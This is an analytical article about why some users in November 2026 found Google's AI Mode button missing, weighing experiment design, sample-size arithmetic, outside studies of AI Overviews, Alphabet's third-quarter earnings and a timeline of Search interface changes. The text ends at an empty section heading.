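Facebook runs thousands of experiments every day and keeps a holdout group, a set of users who get none of the changes, to measure their combined long-term effect. Facebook also withheld ads from this group, and the researcher Avinash Collis realized that the group could therefore be used to measure how ads affect users. The title of his presentation describes this as a nine-year experiment. Facebook depends on advertising, so it was not withholding ads from the group in preparation for giving them up.

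Google ran a large removal test two winters before the sightings. From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, it hid news publishers from 1% of users in eight European Union countries (Tobitt, 2025, *Google says experiment shows news has 'no measurable impact' on ad revenue*). The test hid 13,409 web domains, according to Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025). Daily users fell by 0.8%, and search ad revenue did not change measurably.

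Google ran its European news test while negotiating with publishers under the European Copyright Directive. Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, wrote that the company wanted to counter reports that "vastly overestimate" the value of news to Google. Google thus used the test to strengthen its position in a negotiation, a purpose that nobody has suggested for the missing AI Mode controls. Publishers and consultants questioned the test's design, according to Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*. People argued over Google's motives even though it had announced the test beforehand as "small" and "time-limited", in *Providing more data about news results in the EU*, and had published its reasons and results.

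### What Google could measure

For a test of AI Mode's effect on the business, the main quantity is revenue per user. It is the product of three others:

revenue per user = searches per user × ad clicks per search × revenue per ad click

Hiding AI Mode could move searches per user, ad clicks per search and the price of a click in different directions. If searches per user fell by 2%, clicks per search rose by 3% and the price stayed the same, revenue per user would rise by about 0.9%, because 0.98 × 1.03 ≈ 1.009. Google would need all three measures to understand the result. It would also want to know how much computing it had saved, which this calculation leaves out.

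Searches per user is hard to interpret because people may search more when they like the service or when they haven't found what they wanted. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in an experiment with *The Washington Post*, reported in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. They assigned 37,561 readers by browser cookie, at each reader's first search on the newspaper's site in October or early November 2024. An AI answer appeared above the usual results for 10,922 readers, and 26,639 got only the results. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often. After a search, they were also 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article. They may have become curious, or the answer may not have given them what they wanted. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

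A user who asks AI Mode about smart rings and then types three follow-up questions has made either four searches or one, depending on whether follow-ups count as searches. If Google counts each one, hiding AI Mode could reduce the number of searches even if people look up the same things as before.

Return visits show more clearly whether people value a feature, but they take longer to measure. Someone who loses the AI Mode button might take weeks to form the habit of asking a rival chatbot instead. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) worked on this problem in Google's search ads group and described their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They ended the experiment by showing both groups the same page, so any remaining difference must come from habits people formed during the experiment. To apply this method to AI Mode, Google would give the button back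 and check whether people who had gone without it now used Search less than people who had kept it.

However, Google has to wait until the experiment ends for the answer. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second group, which Google picks anew each day from its ordinary users and shows the altered page for that day only. By comparing this group with the people who have had the same page for weeks, Google can measure how habits are changing while the experiment is still running. There is no evidence that Google used this method in November, but if it did, some people would have lost AI Mode for a day and then got it back, which might explain the replies on X about AI features that vanished "at times".

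Their long-term studies usually took about three months and sometimes reversed the short-term result. A short test might suggest that more ads bring in more money, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile results pages by about half over two years, partly because of these studies. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper behind the post, warns that a short-term effect does not always predict the long-term one. If Google hid AI Mode for two weeks and ad revenue rose, it would still not know whether those users would leave Search by the spring. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the interface much harder to model than changes to the ads, so Google could not easily have replaced a long test with a forecast.

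### Why an incognito window can differ from other sessions

A regular browser keeps its Google cookie between visits, so it stays in the same group. An incognito window gets a new cookie, which gives it a new number from the hash function, so it may land in a different group from the regular window beside it.

Random assignment by cookie could explain why Raleigh found the button missing in incognito mode but present elsewhere, though nobody outside Google knows how the company assigned his session. Assignment by account fits less well, because if he had signed in to the same account everywhere, his other sessions should have lost the button too. Raleigh could have tested this by closing all his incognito windows and opening a new one. The button would probably have come back if Google had assigned sessions randomly by cookie, but not if it had removed the button for all incognito users.

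Cookie assignment may also explain why two of the three sightings came from private windows, even if Google did not target private browsing. A regular browser keeps the same assignment for as long as it keeps its cookie, while someone who opens a new incognito session every day is assigned 30 times in a month. If 1% of sessions are in the test, that person has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 1% for someone who keeps the same cookie.

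Incognito sessions are of little use for measuring return visits, though, because a person who comes back the next day with a new cookie looks like a new user. Google could include these sessions in a comparison of clicks per search but would have to leave them out of a study of habits.

### How easily reporters could miss the test

Reporters had little chance of seeing a small test. If a share *s* of fresh sessions is in the test, the probability that ten independent sessions all miss it is (1 − *s*)^10, or about 90% when *s* is 1%.

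Google has used groups of about this size. Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2016 that John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, had talked of "1% launches". The table compares 1% with other shares.

| Share of sessions in the test | Chance that ten tries all miss it | Tries needed for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 |
| 1% | 90% | 69 |
| 5% | 60% | 14 |
| 25% | 6% | 3 |

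Both columns depend on two assumptions. The first is that the tries are independent, so each needs a new cookie. Reloading the page doesn't create one, and neither does opening a second incognito window while the first is still open, because the two share cookies. The second is that the sessions are eligible for the experiment. Google can restrict an experiment to one country, language or type of device, and a reporter outside the chosen group will see the normal page every time. The Spider's Web reporter used several devices and browsers, but if Google was testing only in the United States, a check from Poland could not have found the test.

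The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on the share of users in the test when every attempt to find it fails. If ten independent and eligible tries all miss, the share is probably below 26%, because at any higher share ten misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. With four tries, one for each check that the publications reported, the limit rises to 53%. Both limits are too high to tell a test on 0.1% of users from one on 10%.

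### How many searches a test needs

Google also needs enough data to tell a real effect from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations in each group is

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest change the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

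Suppose that users click an ad on 5% of searches, a figure chosen for illustration, and that Google wants to detect a relative change of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The difference is 0.0005. This gives

n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005² = 3,040,000

so each group needs about 3 million searches. The required number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, because the difference is squared. To detect a 10% change, Google would need only about 30,000 searches per group.

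Three million searches is not many for Google, which says that it processes "billions of searches per day". Even at one billion a day, a group of 0.1% would make three million searches in three days. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a test with groups of similar size, run for 66 days on a platform where people search for apps. It covered 5.06 million users and 26.3 million searches. Half of the users saw one ad per search, and five smaller groups saw between two and six. If those five groups were equal in size, each made about 2.6 million searches.

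The formula treats every search as independent, so it underestimates how many searches are needed. Some people click ads often and others never do, so 20 searches by one person contain less information than 20 searches by different people. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of searches per person and r measures how alike one person's searches are. With 20 searches per person and an r of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and Google would need nearly 6 million searches per group. Measuring a change in revenue takes even more data, because most searches earn nothing and a few earn a lot, which makes the variance large.

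The effect of hiding an optional button is also hard to detect, because it changes only the searches in which people would have clicked it. If only one search in 20 would have moved to AI Mode, ad clicks on those searches have to change by 20% to change the overall rate by 1%. Google can't simply pick out those searches, since people who never see the button leave no record of whether they would have clicked it. To detect a small change, it would have to use a larger group, run the test for longer or hide more entry points.

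### An outside experiment that hid AI Overviews

Researchers without access to Google's servers can change the search page in the user's browser. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a Chrome extension in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned 1,065 participants in the United States to three groups. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode for every search. All participants had to let the extension run in incognito windows, which would otherwise have shown the ordinary page.

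Agarwal and Sen's extension also recorded when Google had intended to show an AI Overview, so they could focus on the searches that the removal affected. In the revised version of June 2026, which PPC Land describes, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per affected search when the summary was hidden and 0.37 when it was shown. AI Overviews reduced these clicks by 39.8%. The extension made no difference to searches where Google had not planned a summary, as one would expect if the groups were comparable.

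The experiment also lets researchers check simpler methods. In the April draft, people with the ordinary page made 0.38 clicks per search when a summary appeared and 0.63 when none did. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 40%, close to the effect the experiment measured. The comparison happened to work because people clicked about equally often on both kinds of search once the summaries were gone, but nobody could have known this without removing them.

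Agarwal and Sen found no change in ad clicks or in the number of searches per user, but neither result is precise. The April draft had about 29,000 affected searches in the two groups, and people clicked ads on roughly 2% of them. By the rule of thumb above, that is enough to detect a change in ad clicks of roughly a quarter, but not once repeated searches by the same person are taken into account. A 5% change would matter a great deal to Google and would have gone undetected. When the summaries were hidden, searches per user fell by an estimated 5 from an average of 98, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of 12%. Agarwal and Sen had planned the sample around clicks on results, for which a few hundred people were plenty, according to their advance registration of the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

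More than 95% of the people in both groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. An AI Overview is much larger than the AI Mode button, so even fewer people would probably notice a missing button. People who lost the summaries rated Google as highly as everyone else did, but Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that a survey after two weeks might miss a small gain in convenience. He and Sen then swapped the groups, with about 60% of participants still using the extension, and got similar results.

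Only the AI Mode group in the experiment concerns AI Mode directly. Agarwal and Sen forced AI Mode on these users, whereas Google apparently hid it in the tests reported in November. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale. Many others uninstalled the extension or got around it with the "udm=14" code. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably among them, so the average rating would have been lower if everyone had stayed. But people who have to use AI Mode for everything, including finding a website's login page, may well dislike it more than people who choose it for a long question, so the low ratings don't show that users would be happier without the button.

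Agarwal told Seufert that the ideal version of his study would be an experiment run by the platform itself on millions of users, and that "Google must have done that internally". This was a reasonable guess, because Google could measure in a few days, and far more precisely, what took the researchers more than a month.

### Which explanations fit a removal test

A removal test fits most of the published explanations. The small comparison Schwartz described could answer both NewsBytes' question about the button and Spider's Web's question about revenue, because Google records clicks, searches and ad revenue for the same users. Users can't tell from the page which of these measures Google cared about.

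Steele suggested that Google might withhold AI Mode from people it can't track. This fits the evidence only if Google first tried the policy on a random share of signed-out sessions, such as 1%. Users in those sessions would have seen exactly what Raleigh saw.

The test is also consistent with a retreat from AI Mode, because Google would want the same figures on searches, return visits and revenue whether it was considering withdrawing AI Mode or deciding where to put the button. Even the result would not show whether Google would withdraw AI Mode, because if revenue rose in the group without it, Google could either remove the service or try to earn more from it.

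The size of the test group over time would be a better clue. A company preparing to remove a feature usually extends the removal from 0.1% of users to 1%, then 10%, to check that nothing goes wrong, while a holdout group like Facebook's can stay small for years. The three sightings don't show that the group was growing, but with such a small share of users in the test, reporters would have needed hundreds of new sessions to notice any growth.

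## What Alphabet's earnings say about a motive to remove AI Mode

When Alphabet reported its results on 28 October 2026, executives named AI Mode as one cause of slower growth in search revenue. This gave reporters a reason to suspect that Google wanted fewer people to use it. But hiding AI Mode would raise revenue only if enough of the people who lost it went back to searches that earn more, and Alphabet published nothing that shows whether they would.

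### The third-quarter results

"Search & other", the part of Alphabet's accounts that contains Google Search, brought in $63.35 billion in the three months to 30 September, 12% more than a year earlier. Some reports gave $63.25 billion, but the higher figure is almost certainly correct, because Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) takes it from Alphabet's earnings report. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the same figure. The difference is less than 0.2% and does not affect any of the arguments about AI Mode.

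Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, according to *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If it had grown by 17% again in the third, Google would have earned about $66.2 billion from Search, $2.8 billion more than it did.

However, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that queries had grown at their fastest annual rate in five years, and he credited the company's investments in AI. He did not give the rate. He also said that AI Mode queries were three times as long as classic ones on average. If Google counts each follow-up question as a query, some of the growth could come from people asking more questions about the same subject.

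Alphabet's quarterly filing with US regulators shows that paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods. The third-quarter increases combine to give revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12), which matches the growth in search revenue. The nine-month figure implies that clicks grew by roughly 12.5% in the first half of the year, so the slowdown during 2026 came from weaker growth in clicks, not in prices.

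This is what one would expect if people were moving to AI Mode and seeing fewer ads there. The evidence is weak, though, because Alphabet's count includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play and does not separate out AI Mode. A comparison with the previous year also gives a different result, because clicks grew slightly faster in 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, while prices grew more slowly. Both rose by 7% in that earlier quarter, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the earnings call.

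### What Schindler told investors

Schindler named currency effects as a cause of the slowdown, along with the gap in ad revenue between AI Mode and classic search. Google earns much of its revenue abroad, so exchange rates can slow its growth in dollars even when its sales in local currencies keep growing at the same rate.

Schindler expected the gap to narrow, mainly because Google had barely started selling ads in AI Mode outside the United States. He said the company was now taking its "monetization footprint global for the first time" and adding new types of ads at home. He said users clicked sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as unpaid ones, and that Google's research showed people found the ads relevant.

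The click figures don't show whether AI Mode earns as much as classic search, because they compare two kinds of listing within AI Mode. An ad there could do as well as the unpaid product beside it while AI Mode still earned much less than classic search, for example because few answers contained ads. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, also wondered whether the claim would hold for text ads, which lack the pictures that draw people to product listings.

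AI Overviews are a more encouraging precedent for Google. On the October 2025 call, the company said AI Overviews earned about as much as classic search, but its ad tests in AI Mode were still too early to discuss. Google may find it harder to match classic search's revenue in AI Mode because it replaces the page that carries the usual ads.

The difference between the two features would give a company worried about ad revenue a reason to hide AI Mode and leave AI Overviews in place, which is what Search Engine Watch and Gabe reported. But a test of AI Mode run for any other reason would look the same.

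### The sell-off

The 12.6% fall on 29 October erased about $482 billion of Alphabet's market value. Early reports of an 8% fall came out before regular trading opened that morning.

The shortfall in search revenue was far too small to explain the loss in market value by itself. It was $2.8 billion a quarter, or about $11 billion a year, and the loss in market value was more than 40 times that annual figure. Investors must have expected the shortfall to grow, or had other worries as well.

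Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, when analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Much of this gap probably had nothing to do with Search, because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion, or about $0.70 a share before tax, on its holdings in other companies. Its operating income, which excludes those losses, rose 30%.

Spending was a more lasting concern. Alphabet was investing so heavily in data centers that its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, was negative. Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in the quarterly filing, more than seven times Alphabet's revenue for the quarter. The company had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, and had given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centers and power equipment. *Google's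 Q3 Selloff Raises Advertiser Concerns About AI Search* (Osmundson, 2026) linked the sell-off to both AI spending and search ad revenue.

It is therefore unclear how much of the fall was due to AI Mode. Hiding the AI Mode button would have done nothing to reduce the investment losses and little to reduce the spending commitments, so it would have been an odd way to reassure investors, especially without telling them.

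### When hiding AI Mode would raise revenue

Suppose that a share *s* of all searches takes place in AI Mode, and that each of these earns *r* times as much as a classic search. The average revenue per search, as a fraction of what a classic search earns, is

average revenue = (1 − s) + s × r

If 10% of searches are in AI Mode and each earns half as much as a classic search, the average search earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 times as much as a classic search. These numbers are illustrative, because Google has not published *r*.

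Google would gain the missing 5% by removing AI Mode only if every AI Mode search became a classic search. Without AI Mode, some people would not have asked the question at all, and others would take it to a rival such as ChatGPT. The table shows what happens to 100 searches, 10 of them in AI Mode, if a classic search earns 1 unit and an AI Mode search earns 0.5.

| What happens when Google hides AI Mode | Revenue before | Revenue after | Change |
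|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 searches become classic ones | 95 | 100 | +5.3% |
| 5 become classic, 5 are lost | 95 | 95 | None |
| 2 become classic, 8 are lost | 95 | 92 | −3.2% |
| All 10 are lost | 95 | 90 | −5.3% |
| All 10 become classic, but users take 10% of their other searches to a rival | 95 | 91 | −4.2% |

In the first four rows, hiding AI Mode makes Google more money only if the share of AI Mode searches that return as classic ones is greater than *r*. If an AI Mode search earns half as much as a classic search, more than half of the AI Mode searches have to return. The bigger danger for Google, shown in the last row, is that someone who moves to a rival for long questions may start asking it short ones too, including the product searches that earn the most. In this example, losing 6% of the other 90 searches would cancel the gain from getting all 10 AI Mode searches back as classic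 ones.

People may also use AI Mode mostly for questions that would earn little in any kind of search. Few companies would pay much to advertise next to a question about heart rate during deep sleep, for example. Suppose 80% of AI Mode searches came back to classic search but earned only 60% as much as a typical search there. Google would then earn 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 units for each AI Mode search it gave up, slightly less than the 0.5 it earned before.

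Schindler's remark could mean two things. He may have meant that Google would have earned more in the third quarter if AI Mode had not existed. In that case, enough people were using AI Mode instead of classic search that removing AI Mode would raise revenue, at least for a while. Or he may have meant that Google would have earned more if AI Mode had made as much per search as classic search does. This is true whenever *r* is below 1, even if every AI Mode search is an extra one and removing the feature would lose money. Google's public position is closer to the second reading, because it argues that AI leads people to search more and does not simply replace their old searches. Google has an obvious interest in that argument, and nobody outside the company can check it without a figure for query growth.

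The formula also gives a rough idea of whether AI Mode could have caused the whole slowdown. Suppose AI Mode had almost no effect on revenue in mid-2025, when it was new, and that by the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of searches and an *r* of 0.5. To cut growth from 17% to 12% on its own, it would have had to reach about 18% of searches one quarter later. Such a fast rise is possible, but the other causes probably mattered too.

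Hiding AI Mode would probably also reduce computing costs, so it could raise profit even if revenue stayed the same. Google has already committed to buying so much equipment that the direct savings might be small in the short run, but it could rent the spare computers to cloud customers. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet had a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion. With that much demand, Google could be renting out any computer it uses for AI Mode. This may be a better financial reason to limit AI Mode than ad revenue, although none of the reporters who wrote about the missing button suggested it.

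### More ads in AI Mode

Google can also narrow the gap by raising *r*, as it told investors it would. In the example above, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase revenue from 95 to 98 units. Hiding AI Mode would achieve the same only if users made 80% of their AI Mode searches in classic Search instead, and Google would risk losing users to a rival.

On the day of the results, Google announced that it would expand ads in AI Mode to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were to follow in the fourth quarter. AI Mode had no ads outside the United States before this expansion, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026).

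That would explain part of the revenue gap. Where AI Mode has no ads, *r* is zero. Suppose an AI Mode search in the United States earned 80% as much as a classic one, and half of all AI Mode searches came from countries without these ads. If classic searches earned the same everywhere, the worldwide average for *r* would be 0.4, and Google could double it by selling ads equally well in the other countries. The actual gain will be smaller at first, because the ten new countries are a small part of the more than 150 countries and territories with AI Mode.

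The second change was the US launch of "multiturn ads", which can appear under the answers to follow-up questions. Someone might ask how smart rings track sleep, then ask about battery life, and then ask which ring to buy for under $200. The third question is the most valuable to a company that sells rings. If Google could show an ad only after the first question, and that ad earned as much as a classic search, a four-question conversation would earn a quarter as much per question as classic search.

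Google went ahead with the multiturn ads after the sell-off. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, found them working when he tried AI Mode on 6 November, a week after Raleigh's post. By 22 November, people had seen ads as late as the fourth follow-up question, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*. Advertisers in the United States could not opt out, whatever their doubts about the format.

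Google was therefore increasing the number of ads in AI Mode during the same two weeks in which people reported that the controls were missing. This is evidence that Google had not decided to abandon AI Mode. But Google would have had a good reason to test how AI Mode affected revenue then, because the value of the new ads depends on how much AI Mode earned and how many classic searches it replaced before the ads arrived.

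### Whether the gap will last

Google has more reason to withdraw AI Mode if the revenue gap is permanent, and commentators disagreed about this.

Washenko (2026), in *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries*, thought that ads in more markets could make AI Mode profitable. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concluded that AI Mode, AI Overviews and classic search were becoming one product. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, had already described the two AI features as "one seamless search experience". If Google is merging them, it can't easily drop AI Mode after a poor quarter and has a strong incentive to make the ads work, though neither point shows that they will.

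Duane Forrester (2026) was more pessimistic. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, he judged that every reason Google gave for the slowdown was temporary "except one". The exception is apparently AI Mode, which he described as growing faster than its revenue. If AI Mode keeps taking a larger share of searches, Google has to raise *r* quickly to keep average revenue from falling. In the example, average revenue is 95% of the classic level when AI Mode has 10% of searches. If its share doubled to 20%, *r* would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to keep the average at 95%.

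*Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) suggests why the gap might last. Marketers picture a purchase as a funnel, in which many people learn about a product, fewer compare models and fewer still buy one. Jarboe argues that AI Mode moves searches toward the top of the funnel. A company will pay more for a click from someone who is ready to buy a smart ring than from someone who has just learned that such rings exist, because the second person is less likely to buy, and showing more ads in more countries would not change that.

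Jarboe's argument is plausible, but it is a poor reason to remove AI Mode. If people are asking early questions that they would not have put to classic search, AI Mode lowers the average revenue per search without reducing total revenue, and hiding it would gain Google nothing. That lower average would be a reason to remove AI Mode only if people had also moved their more valuable searches there, such as the one for a ring under $200, and Google earned less from them than in classic search. Multiturn ads are an attempt to earn more from those searches.

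In November it was too early to tell who was right. Abu-Fadel notes that the results don't show how quickly the new ads will narrow the gap. Rijo found that Google doesn't tell advertisers which question in a conversation an ad followed, so they can't easily find out either. The next useful evidence will probably be Alphabet's fourth-quarter results, which will cover about the first two months of the expansion.

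### The argument from timing

Google could have started the test well before Raleigh noticed the missing button, so his posting the day after the sell-off doesn't show that the sell-off caused the test. The third quarter had ended four weeks before the sell-off, and growth had already slipped in the second quarter. If Google wanted to know whether AI Mode was reducing its revenue, it had reason to start a test in the summer or early fall. The same concern could have led to both the test and Schindler's remarks, without any influence from the share price.

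The chance of a coincidence depends on how close together the two events must be. If someone notices a missing AI Mode control about once every three months, at random, the chance of a sighting within two days of the results is only about 2%. But people would have connected the two events even if the gap had been longer. When Gabe posted on 13 November, more than two weeks after the results, some people still suspected that revenue was the reason. The chance of at least one sighting within two weeks is about 14%, and it would be higher if the fall in the shares made people look more closely at Google's pages.

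Three sightings in two weeks might also suggest that something changed around the end of October, such as a test starting or expanding. Raleigh's post could equally have prompted others to look. A dated incognito screenshot from before 29 October with the AI Mode button missing would show that the sell-off did not cause the test, but nobody has published one.

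## What Google changed in Search before and after the sightings

Google spent 2025 and most of 2026 adding entry points to AI Mode, and it added more in the two weeks after Gabe's sighting. These changes are a better guide to the company's direction than three reports of missing controls, but only if we distinguish tests from releases. A test reaches some users and may be withdrawn, while a release goes to everyone eligible, often over several days or weeks. A single user can't tell which they are seeing, so the last column of the table is based on what Google confirmed and how widely people saw each change.

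| First reported | Change | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI Mode button inside the homepage search box | Full release in July 2025 |
| May 2025 | AI Mode button in place of "I'm Feeling Lucky" | Apparently dropped |
| April 2026 | "Enter AI Mode" label on a button in AI Overviews | Test, outcome unknown |
| August 2026 | Three AI shortcuts in place of the "Google Search" button | Release under way in November |
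| August 2026 | AI Overviews that open in full, with the "Ask anything" box | Live for some desktop searches in August, no announcement |
| September 2026 | AI Mode button in the search bar on the results page | Test, outcome unknown |
| October 2026 | Sidebar of past AI searches | Release from 19 November |
| October 2026 | Loss of the "Export to Docs" shortcut in AI Mode | Apparently a general removal |
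| November 2026 | Temporary threads in AI Mode | Release from 17 November |
| November 2026 | Questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode | Test |
| November 2026 | AI Mode button that switches between the two interfaces | Release from 25 November |

The list probably overrepresents additions, because people notice a new button more easily than a missing one. Google may have removed other AI controls without anyone writing about it.

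### The AI Mode button in 2025

Google began testing the AI Mode button in May 2025. Search Engine Roundtable published *Google Tests AI Mode Button On Google Search Box* (2025) on 12 May, with screenshots that a user had posted over the weekend. They show a gray button inside the homepage search box that gained color when the user hovered over it.

The June date refers to a later design. In *Homepage tests AI Mode button right in the Search bar*, Li (2025) describes a pill-shaped button to the right of the microphone, with a colorful animation when the page loaded. He saw it while enrolled in Search Labs. PPC Land's *Google begins testing AI Mode button directly in homepage search bar* treats this design as the start of testing. It also mentions the May experiments, but only the version that replaced "I'm Feeling Lucky".

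The release followed in July, about ten weeks after the first screenshots. Search Engine Land's *Google homepage search box rolling out AI Mode button* reports that Schwartz saw the button in Chrome and Microsoft Edge whether or not he was signed in, but in Safari only when signed in. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Button Now On Home Page Search Box* (2025) reported on 21 July that Rajan Patel had confirmed the release. The Keyword's *Google rolls out AI Mode button on its homepage* quotes him as writing, "Yup, just rolled it out on google.com." Signed-out Chrome users therefore had the button from the beginning, another reason to think that Raleigh's incognito window would normally have shown it.

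### Tests and one removal before the sell-off

During 2026 Google worked on the places where users move from classic search to AI Mode. In April it tested a plainer label, "Enter AI Mode", on a button in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Enter AI Mode Button For AI Overviews* (2026). The button usually had some variation of "see more", which could also mean more search results.

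In May Google announced a larger change, to the search box. *Ask AI or just Google it* (GBH, 2026) describes a box that grows with longer questions and accepts pictures, videos and files, as part of a merger of AI and traditional web search. In August Google released AI Mode in Chrome's address bar, but this release covered only the United Kingdom (Cubbins, 2026, *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK*).

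The status of the longer AI Overviews is less clear. Schwartz called them a test on 28 August and could reproduce them. He complained that they pushed the ordinary links far down the page. Three days later, Kerns (2026) wrote in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that Google had started showing them for some searches, apparently only on desktop. Google had not announced anything, and users would have seen the same page whether it was running a large test or quietly releasing the feature for selected queries.

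In the September test, Google put an AI Mode button in the search bar above the results. Dwayne Cubbins, who had written about the British release, posted a screenshot on 15 September and complained that the ordinary search button was gone, so he had to press Enter to run a regular search. Schwartz could not reproduce the AI Mode button at first but soon did, and he had no trouble running a regular search. He found that the button did not appear for every query or suggestion, and wondered whether Google was testing several versions.

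However, AI Mode also lost a feature in October. On 22 October, a week before the sell-off, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Search just lost a handy research feature* that the "Export to Docs" shortcut, which turned an answer into an editable document, was missing on both desktop and mobile. She found that the menu that had contained it now offered only "About this response". Reinstalling an older version of the app did not bring the shortcut back, so Google had probably made the change on its own servers.

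This looked quite different from the November sightings. Several users complained in Google's support forums, and the reporter who checked found the shortcut missing on both kinds of device, as one would expect from a general removal. The removal also shows that Google was willing to cut a useful part of AI Mode before its shares fell. But people used the shortcut to take answers out of AI Mode, not to open it, and Google's separate Gemini app still had the shortcut. Keverenge wondered whether the company wanted people to do such work in its dedicated AI tools instead. Google had not explained the removal or told users whether the shortcut would return.

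### From a small test to the worldwide homepage

Google's homepage redesign is the best-documented case of a limited test that Google later released. It began with the August test, in which three AI shortcuts replaced the "Google Search" button for some signed-out visitors. Search Engine Roundtable could not tell at first whether this was a test or a release (*Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons*, 2026). Stein then replied that it was "a small test on desktop".

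Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the shortcuts had replaced both old buttons, but Android Authority and The Next Web wrote that "I'm Feeling Lucky" was still there. The consultant Marie Haynes posted a screenshot with other buttons under the box, so Google may have been trying several designs.

In August, it was uncertain whether Google would release the design. The Next Web warned that most of what Google tests never reaches a general release, and Google's own figures for 2023 support this, with about 28 launches for every 100 live experiments. By 20 November, however, Mehta was reporting a worldwide release of a homepage with the same three shortcuts, which had previously been in a menu behind the plus sign in the search box. Google was phasing out the "Google Search" button but keeping "I'm Feeling Lucky".

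The new homepage also had a sidebar for returning to earlier AI searches. Stein announced only the sidebar in his post of 19 November, and the news about the "Google Search" button comes from Mehta. Stein wrote that the sidebar had "made a big difference" in testing. Mehta took this to refer to the August test, but the reports from August don't mention a sidebar. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search*, connects the sidebar with a different test, which he had described five weeks earlier.

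That earlier article, Schwartz's *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page* (2026), describes a left-hand column on the ordinary results page with the user's past conversations, a control for starting a new one in AI Mode, and the settings. The November homepage therefore seems to combine the shortcuts from August with the sidebar from October. Google released the shortcuts a little over three months after they were first reported, and the sidebar after about five weeks.

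Schwartz posted on 30 October that he was seeing the sidebar in his results and that Google had not fully released it. Raleigh reported his missing button the same day. Google was giving one user an extra way into AI Mode while another had lost one, which fits better with a comparison of several designs than with a decision to scale back AI Mode. The two changes could have been related, since a sidebar with its own control for AI Mode makes a second button in the search box less necessary, and Google might have tried a page without it. There is no direct evidence for this, and the published descriptions of the altered pages don't mention a sidebar.

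The word "small" accurately described the August test but did not indicate what Google would do next. If Google had called the November removal a small test, a later release would still have been possible. A better sign of Google's plans was how easily other people could see the change. Kerns tried several browsers and countries in August and saw only the old homepage. Schwartz had the sidebar for about three weeks before its official release, and in September he needed only a day or two to reproduce the button on the results page. Every published attempt to reproduce the missing AI Mode controls failed. If Google had been extending that removal to more people, reporters would probably have begun to see it by late November, provided some were still looking.

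### What pressing Enter still does

A user who types a question on the new homepage and presses Enter still gets classic search. According to Mehta, users also get classic search when they click one of the suggested searches that appear as they type, unless they choose an AI Mode suggestion. Stein had made the same promise about the August test and added that most people search by pressing Enter.

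The redesign therefore changed the choices on the page much more than it changed the default. People who have always pressed Enter to search may not notice any difference, but those who used to click "Google Search" now see AI shortcuts in that position and may try one.

Google phased out the button marked "Google Search" without giving up search, because people could reach the same results by pressing a key. It could likewise remove the AI Mode button without giving up AI Mode.

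### Other changes after the sightings

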